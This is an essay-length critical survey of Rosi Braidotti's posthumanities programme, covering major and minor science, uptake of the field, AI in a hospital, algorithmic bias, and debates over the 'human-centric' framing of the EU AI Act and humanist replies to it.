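Fitzgerald and Katz (2025), in *Joseph K. visits the sick house*, approach the medical posthumanities through literature. They criticise what they call the medical romance, in which illness shatters a patient's identity and telling the story restores it, because it makes patients whose stories stay broken seem to have failed. They want doctors to accept such stories as they are. They take their definition of the posthumanities from an author other than Braidotti. The word "critical" was also in use four years before the *Philosophy Today* essay, when Viney, Callard and Woods (2015), in *Critical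 medical humanities*, called for a field that would look beyond the meeting of doctor and patient and work more closely with activists and with queer and disability studies.

### Major and minor science

Braidotti uses a contrast from Deleuze and Guattari to explain what makes a field critical. Major, or royal, science looks for stable laws and has institutional support. Minor, or nomad, science follows materials and problems as they change. In one of their examples, the masons of Gothic cathedrals cut stones to fit as the building rose, while practitioners of royal science preferred a plan drawn on paper in advance.

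Braidotti contrasts major knowledge, which serves profit, with minor knowledge, which communities make for their own ends. She finds both in the digital humanities. She places digitised archives and concordances (indexes of the words in a text) on the major side, and says they run parallel to the commercial use of personal data by companies such as Facebook. She places artists and activists on the minor side, along with citizen science and citizen journalism, in which people without professional posts gather data or report news.

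Braidotti's contrast between major and minor science combines two separate questions, how people investigate and whom they do it for. Since 1900, unpaid volunteers in North America have counted birds every winter under fixed rules to find stable trends. Their purpose is minor, but their method is major. An online retailer that changes its prices by the minute has the opposite combination, because it follows a constant flux and seeks no universal law, but does so for profit.

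Archives are just as hard to classify. SlaveVoyages, a database built by university researchers, records more than 36,000 slaving voyages and is free for anyone to search. Institutions support it, but it also serves the descendants of people whom older archives treated as cargo.

Susen complains that Braidotti objects to binaries but creates one herself by caricaturing mainstream research and romanticising grassroots research. Braidotti denies that the relation is binary and says there is constant negotiation between the two kinds of science. The examples of the birds and the database support her denial, but they also make the labels less useful for deciding which research to back.

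The contrast matters to her because she sees universities as following a business model, with a few academic stars at the top, a "precariat" of temporary and underpaid lecturers at the bottom, and students who leave with large debts and poor job prospects. She proposes community-driven work in shared spaces instead, without competition or hierarchy. Sellner adds, from *Posthuman Knowledge*, that Braidotti wants academics to produce less and have more time to think. This would suit a professor with a permanent post better than a lecturer on a nine-month contract, who probably does plenty of unpaid community work already and needs a salary more than a shared space.

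### When marginal knowledge is bad

Braidotti concedes in a parenthesis that digital activism at the margins includes a "sizable right-wing political component". The point is serious because it means that being marginal does not make knowledge good.

Braidotti and Fuller state that being transversal does not make a field critical, and their best evidence comes from war. A Chinese military text from 1999 described conflict waged through finance, media, law and smuggling as well as weapons, and in 2013 a Russian general wrote about "non-linear" warfare in similar terms. Braidotti and Fuller conclude that war itself has become "post-disciplinary". They warn that the posthuman without an ethics or an analysis of power risks becoming an advertisement for the Anthropocene.

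Braidotti needs her affirmative ethics to distinguish good minor knowledge from bad. It can rule out a racist forum, for example, because although the members may gain friends and a sense of purpose, they are motivated by resentment and attack other people's power to act.

A harder case is a group of parents who believe that a vaccine made their children autistic. They are unpaid, distrust drug companies, read across several disciplines, and have turned their distress into collective action. Most of the criteria Sellner lists from *Posthuman Knowledge*, such as non-profit work, community and critical distance, seem to favour them. The problem is that their central belief is false. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

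Braidotti can reply that unvaccinated children may catch measles, which reduces their powers and may kill them. That is a good reason to oppose the group, but it depends on knowing what the vaccine does, and this knowledge came from a national health register, which is major science. Her claim that thinking aims at adequate understanding does not supply the missing test of truth. In the lecture, she says that an adequate expression is adequate to one's "intensity", meaning the ability to process pain and draw knowledge from it, and the parents may well have that ability. Her ethics helps to decide what knowledge is for, but here, as in the dispute over the heat at El Ejido, only evidence can show who is right.

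### Lists and findings

*Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer?*, an unsigned ArtReview review of her later book *Posthuman Feminism*, complains instead that the attempt to include every perspective, human or not, ends in "a tepid literature review" with little argument. For example, the reviewer objects that Braidotti says binary oppositions serve power but doesn't explain why readers should give up binaries as such.

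The complaint also applies to parts of the earlier work. In the second lecture, Braidotti asks where the programmes are for migrant, disabled, "trailer park" or children's humanities. These fields would belong to what she calls the "missing people", whose knowledge never appeared on the official maps. In the pandemic essay, she gives much the same list as examples of new research clusters, but reports no findings from them.

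She could answer that a cartography is supposed to be a survey, which can reveal who is absent. She could also point to cases in which combining perspectives was productive. The pandemic essay cites Rob Nixon's 2011 book on "slow violence", the gradual harm that toxic waste or a changing climate does, mostly to poor people. Nixon brought together postcolonial critics, who had often neglected the land, and environmental writers, who had often neglected empire. Fuller and Nikita Mazurov, in the special issue that Fuller edited with Braidotti, used digital forensics to follow leaked video files across sharing sites.

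These are good answers to the charge that joining perspectives is pointless. But Nixon joined two bodies of work because each lacked something the other had. The reviewer objects to joining all of them, and Braidotti gives no rule for leaving any out. Sellner is kinder and calls Braidotti's work a creative and ambitious synthesis, though not a set of original ideas.

### Who has taken it up

Braidotti says the posthumanities are "already here", and that one can verify this empirically. In a note to their 2019 introduction, Braidotti and Fuller list over a dozen centres and projects in nine countries, including the Posthumanities Hub at KTH in Stockholm, the Posthumanism Research Institute at Brock University in Canada, and work on posthuman teaching at the University of the Western Cape. The list shows how widely interest had spread but not its scale, because it gives no budgets or staff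 and student numbers.

The lists are also broad. One entry is an Oxford institute for the future of humanity, presumably the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. Bostrom is a leading transhumanist, not a posthumanist in Braidotti's sense. Another entry is a book series, Cary Wolfe's "Posthumanities". Braidotti credits the word to a book Wolfe published in 2010, three years before *The Posthuman*.

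The digital humanities are the clearest case of a field that Braidotti renamed. They had a substantial handbook by 2004 and, according to the *Philosophy Today* essay, at least six journals and an international network of centres by 2019. In the pandemic essay, she even claims that all the contemporary humanities are digital humanities. If that includes a seminar on Homer because it meets by video, the term no longer distinguishes one field from the rest of the humanities.

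Braidotti's influence after 2019 is easier to see in individual articles. Goodley cites her repeatedly and both uses and criticises her ideas, testing them against the treatment of disabled people. The Stockholm hub is linked to her through collaboration, since its founder, Cecilia Åsberg, edited a book on the posthumanities with her in 2018.

The programme has had less influence in other fields. The 2023 paper *What does One Health want?* finds only limited engagement with posthumanism in One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as linked. Vets, doctors and ecologists in that field already study non-human things across disciplines, so they came close to meeting two of Braidotti's three tests independently of her work.

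## Studying technology and AI outside humanist and corporate frames

Braidotti wants scholars to study technology outside both the humanist and the corporate frame. In the corporate frame, researchers value knowledge by the profit it brings and leave out the subject. Braidotti and Fuller write that technoscience (science bound up with the technologies it produces) becomes posthuman by "bracketing subjectivity" through its methods and models. For example, an engineer can measure how fast a courier responds to an app without asking what the courier thinks of the job.

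In the humanist frame, people respond to new technology by appealing to traditional human values. Braidotti's example in *The Posthuman* is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who defends universal values as a remedy for the nationalism and fragmentation that come with globalisation. Braidotti calls this "reactive" because she thinks it restores the old individual instead of asking how technology and global markets have changed that individual. In her 2016 essay on critical theory, she accuses Jürgen Habermas and Francis Fukuyama of "moral and cognitive panic". This is unfair to Habermas, who argued that people whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see themselves as the authors of their own lives.

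### An invented example: AI in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays.

A manager in the corporate frame would ask how many scans the system reads in an hour, whether it makes fewer mistakes than the radiologists, and what it costs. Patients benefit when the answers are good, but a good average can hide a higher error rate for some groups. When Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested X-ray classifiers on American data in 2021, the software wrongly cleared sick patients more often if they were women, Black or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

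A humanist on the hospital's ethics committee would ask whether patients consented, whether they can get an explanation, and whether a doctor can overrule the software. She would probably ask about discrimination too, since she believes in equal dignity. She is more likely to overlook how the software affects the doctor. A radiologist with half a minute for each scan may agree with it almost automatically, which makes her power to overrule it mostly nominal.

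A researcher in Braidotti's frame would study a radiologist and cancer-detection software as parts of one assemblage. She would also ask who labelled the training scans and for what pay, who profits from the patients' data, and where the data centre gets its water. But she could miss the most basic question of whether the system finds the cancers. Braidotti's tests for a posthuman field allow researchers to count them but don't require it. Mapping the assemblage also doesn't establish whom a family could sue if the hospital misses a tumour.

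### Posthuman analysis, humanist norms

Braidotti's main criticism of research on technology is that researchers show how closely humans are tied to animals and machines, but go back to humanism when they need an ethics. In the *Philosophy Today* essay, she calls the dominant practice of technoscience "analytically post-humanist, but normatively neo-humanist". Neo-humanism is a renewed and usually more inclusive appeal to human values as the basis of ethics.

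She names four of them. The primatologist Frans de Waal found the roots of empathy in other animals and drew lessons for human society. The sociologist Nikolas Rose studied how genetics and brain science change the way people understand and manage themselves. Another sociologist, Manuel Castells, described a society organised around electronic networks. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies help to shape moral decisions. An ultrasound scan, for instance, presents the foetus as a possible patient and its parents as people with a choice to make.

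In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti criticises both Rose and Verbeek. She argues that Rose follows Foucault in treating the subject as a process made of relations, but then brings back Kant's morally responsible individual. Verbeek, she says, moves moral intention from the human mind into the device and adds an updated humanist ethics. She answers that technology is "normatively neutral". A drone, for example, has no moral view of its own about firing on a house that shelters both a target and civilians.

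The combination is incoherent only if the ethics depends on something the analysis denies. It would be contradictory to say that humans have rights because they alone can reason, and also that apes reason as humans do. But one can believe that humans are animals with no special place in the universe and still give them rights because they suffer, make plans and need protection from the powerful. Chimpanzees share some of these features, which may be a reason to give them some rights too.

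The objection to Rose is stronger, since holding people responsible seems to require an individual who can answer for what she does. But relations can produce such an individual, which is all Rose's position requires. Parents and teachers, for example, turn a child who cannot keep a promise into an adult who can.

Braidotti's better complaint is that this research neglects power. Her example is the supposed moral duty to look after one's own health, which is often unfair but isn't self-contradictory.

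Braidotti also combines posthuman analysis with humanist ideals, and her favourite of these is freedom. In her 2013 book she says she cannot separate the good parts of humanism from the bad, because individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. This gives both humanists and Braidotti reason to be careful with these ideals.

In the same book, Braidotti praises a 2012 article in *The Economist* for responding to autonomous robots with a call for experiments rather than a return to humanist values. Yet the magazine's proposals, though sensible, could all have been written by a humanist. It argued that the law should settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when a robot goes wrong, and that machines should explain their reasoning and make judgements that seem right to most people.

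### Why Braidotti is not a transhumanist

Braidotti shares with transhumanists the belief that technology is changing what humans are, and she calls herself a technophile, but she rejects their project of enhancement. In the 2016 essay, she objects that transhumanists reduce the human to the brain, and that they contradict themselves by combining radical change with Enlightenment values such as rationality and liberal individualism. This contradiction is no more real than the one she finds in Rose, because a person can want to live for two hundred years and still hold Enlightenment values.

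In that essay she criticises Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose project on "super intelligence", she says, argued for human enhancement through links between brains and computers. This is a poor description of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the institute's director, Nick Bostrom. The book is mainly a warning about machines that outthink people, and Bostrom doubts that brain implants are a promising route to them.

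Braidotti makes a better argument later, in *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), where she asks, as a feminist and a member of the LGBTQ+ community, who will get the enhancements, by what procedures and for what purpose. She also accuses transhumanists of neglecting the present state of the earth for a distant future, and of ignoring every social and economic issue. The last charge is too sweeping, because James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a transhumanism in which everyone has access to enhancement. It better fits the technology billionaires she has in mind, whose plans to settle Mars she calls a fantasy.

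### Machine learning in 2019 and since

Braidotti and Fuller called machine learning a "totemic indicator of posthumanity" partly because it can abstract. Researchers arrived at neural networks by simplifying the idea of a nervous system, and the networks then find patterns of their own, which may lead beyond the conditions their makers started from. Braidotti and Fuller connected this ability with forecasts that machines would surpass people in jobs from driving to law, and concluded that humans and their needs were losing their place at the centre of the economy.

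The other reason is that machine learning is generic. Its designers train a system on examples so that it can handle cases outside those examples, and they try to build in as few assumptions about its purpose as possible. Braidotti and Fuller saw this as a kind of rationality whose limits humans had not set in advance, though they compared it only to "minimal forms of reason".

That was reasonable in 2019, when most systems did one job, such as labelling photographs. The paper's example was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Today a single model can draft a contract, write software and work through a long task as an agent with little supervision. Systems that help solve important open problems, like those that led STOC to change its rules, show more than a minimal form of reason. The paper's point about generality has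 therefore held up very well, but its caution is now out of date. Its economic claim has not yet come true, because people still do most of the world's paid work.

Braidotti and Fuller also warned that these systems can entrench racism by learning a pattern and repeating it. They cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record. They also cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a risk score used by American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the score rated 45 per cent of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people.

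The company behind the score replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that if the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect score with this property must wrongly flag or wrongly clear people more often in one group than in the other. Someone has to decide which kind of equality defendants are owed, and a humanist concept such as rights is useful for that decision.

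### Braidotti on AI in 2025

In the 2025 essay, Braidotti accuses the AI industry of false universality. She argues that companies promote a "corporate pan-humanism", in which one humanity advances together with AI, although people differ greatly in their power to shape the technology or profit from it. She says that algorithms favour results that fit dominant norms and treat difference as "error" or "noise". The worst cases she gives are border control, surveillance and military drones, where such algorithms may help decide who counts as a suspect.

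This seems to conflict with her earlier statement that technology is normatively neutral. The two claims are compatible if she meant only that machines have no moral intentions of their own, since a tool without intentions can still affect people unequally.

Braidotti also writes of "existential threats", by which she means the danger from a centralised and unchecked business model rather than from machines that escape human control. She wants regulation, "for instance along the lines proposed by the European Commission", and alternative systems with open access, decentralised networks and community projects. Marginalised groups could then reclaim AI for their own purposes. She gives no example, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, provides one. It collected recordings from Māori speakers, used them to build speech recognition for the language, and kept control of the data.

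Other uses of AI could defeat her purpose. *Humanism strikes back?* (2025), an article on generative AI and self-development, warns that posthumanists may end up promoting technologies that revive humanist and anthropocentric expansion. A chatbot that coaches its user to become a more productive individual would be an example, even if the conversation feels relational.

### The case against a "human-centric" AI Act

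The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and one of its stated purposes is to promote "human-centric" AI. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Braidotti's programme to argue that a human-centric approach is the wrong foundation for regulating AI.

Krištofík first notes that the Act never defines the term. The expert group that advised the Commission gave the fullest definition, which grants human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". The group also mentioned the environment and other living beings, but only as parts of "the human ecosystem". He concludes that the approach sets humans against machines and values the rest of nature for its use to humans.

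He then asks who this human is. The risks that European advisers wanted to avoid, such as the devaluation of human skills, suggest to him an individual who owns property, works, makes choices and draws self-esteem from a job. Like Braidotti, he thinks this figure leaves many people out. It also leads the law to rely on a person who can understand and control an AI system, although many such systems reach their results in ways nobody can fully explain. He thinks better drafting would not help because the fault lies in the underlying picture of the human.

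His alternative is an "ontocentric" jurisprudence, one centred on everything that exists. He takes it partly from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the expert group and later called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". In Floridi's information ethics, everything that exists is part of one informational environment, the "infosphere", and has some value of its own. Krištofík thinks Floridi and Braidotti fit together because both draw on Spinoza. He does not want to repeal the Act. He wants courts and regulators to reinterpret it, and legislators to redesign it gradually:

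| Part of the Act | Human-centric reading | Krištofík's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A person controls the system and approves its output | Developers, users and others keep the whole assemblage accountable through transparency and constant monitoring |
| Explainability (Articles 13 and 17) | The system's decision makes sense to its overseer | Everyone the system affects knows enough to take part in governing it |
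| Environmental protection (Article 1) | A late addition to the list of aims | Regulators assess environmental impact from the outset and protect nature for its own sake |
| Supervision | Authorities command and control | Authorities also track effects on society and nature, and give excluded groups a voice |

He would also have regulators ask whose interests the Act's risk categories and rights assessments leave out.

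The hospital example supports part of this view, because the radiologist's signature protects nobody if she has no time to disagree. The law should therefore look at the staffing and the supplier as well. Krištofík cites a study of AI in courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella to show that accountability improves when judges make the system part of their workflow instead of treating it as an outside tool.

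But the Act is less rigid than he suggests. He writes of "absolute oversight", whereas Article 14 requires oversight only for high-risk systems, and in proportion to the risk. The 2024 text also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident. Regulators could extend these rules without a new theory of being. Mühlhoff (2025) also views AI systems as assemblages, but treats this as a critical stance rather than a metaphysical claim.

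Krištofík's proposal also carries a risk. He hopes that giving up the assumption that humans must always control AI will free it from "rigid oversight" and encourage innovation, but looser oversight would also benefit the supplier of the X-ray system. Shared responsibility is valuable, but somebody should still have the power to switch the system off.

Among non-humans, Krištofík chiefly wants to protect the environment, and he sets aside legal personhood for AI. Yet he describes Floridi's ethics as giving equal value to everything with an informational character, which would include AI software. Floridi lets stronger claims override this basic value, but Krištofík doesn't rank the claims, so a regulator choosing between a wetland and a data centre couldn't tell from his account which has the stronger one.

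In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation*, Carrigan criticises Braidotti for assuming that extending legal subjectivity beyond humans is progressive. He sees the appeal of doing this for nature, but points out that a firm could use the legal status of its factory robots to shield itself from legal challenge.

Braidotti recommends the Commission's approach to regulation, so she appears less hostile to it than the lawyer who applies her ideas. One can also criticise the corporate side of European policy without using her ideas. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Flores Moleón (2026) compares the Act with a voluntary code for general-purpose AI and the expert group's guidelines, and warns of regulatory capture and dependence on private infrastructure.

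### Humanist replies

Some critics think European law is not humanist enough. Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), in *Between Principle and Practice*, find that the AI Act only partly fulfils the aims of digital humanism, a movement to make technology serve human values. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, agrees with Floridi that AI is inevitably human-centred, but draws the opposite conclusion from this. She defines AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to do human cognitive labour, as when alarm clocks replaced the "knocker-uppers" who were paid to wake people. Such a relationship can enhance human labour, replace it harmlessly or displace it harmfully, and she argues that hiding the human part makes it harder to tell which is happening. Her account is relational, like Braidotti's, but it puts humans at the centre.

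Rehmann (2026) gives a more hostile, Marxist reply in *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, an essay in *Historical Materialism*. He traces a line of anti-humanism from Louis Althusser through Deleuze, Foucault and the early Judith Butler to Karen Barad, a theorist who bases a posthumanism on quantum physics. He argues that these thinkers make acting subjects disappear. If nothing is specific to humans, he says, people escape responsibility for how they shape themselves through nature and lose the ability to act against ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist" transhumanism.

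Braidotti is not among the thinkers Rehmann sets out to examine, although Deleuze and Foucault are two of her main sources. The charge fits her less well than it fits them, because she insists on keeping the subject so that someone can be held accountable, and she opposes the same transhumanists. It still partly applies to her, since she has no rule for deciding which part of an assemblage is responsible for a harm.

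Braidotti has more difficulty answering the neo-humanists she admires. Her co-editor Paul Gilroy regards colonialism and fascism as betrayals of the Enlightenment's ideals, and holds Europeans to account for them in the name of a humanity without races. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti reports that theorists of race distrust attempts to deconstruct a kind of subject that Black people never had the chance to be. She nevertheless counts Gilroy's view as a form of critical posthumanism. Like Rose and Verbeek, Gilroy combines a critique of "Man" with humanist norms, but he puts power at the centre of his analysis. Her different verdicts suggest that she objects to Rose and Verbeek's neglect of power rather than to a contradiction between that critique and those norms.

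She also mentions Ubuntu, the African humanism often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. It starts from relations, as Braidotti does, and it can support rights. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to Ubuntu to explain why even a murderer keeps the right to life and dignity. But the saying is only about people, so someone who wanted to protect a river or a chimpanzee on the same basis would have to argue that they too belong to the relations that make a person.
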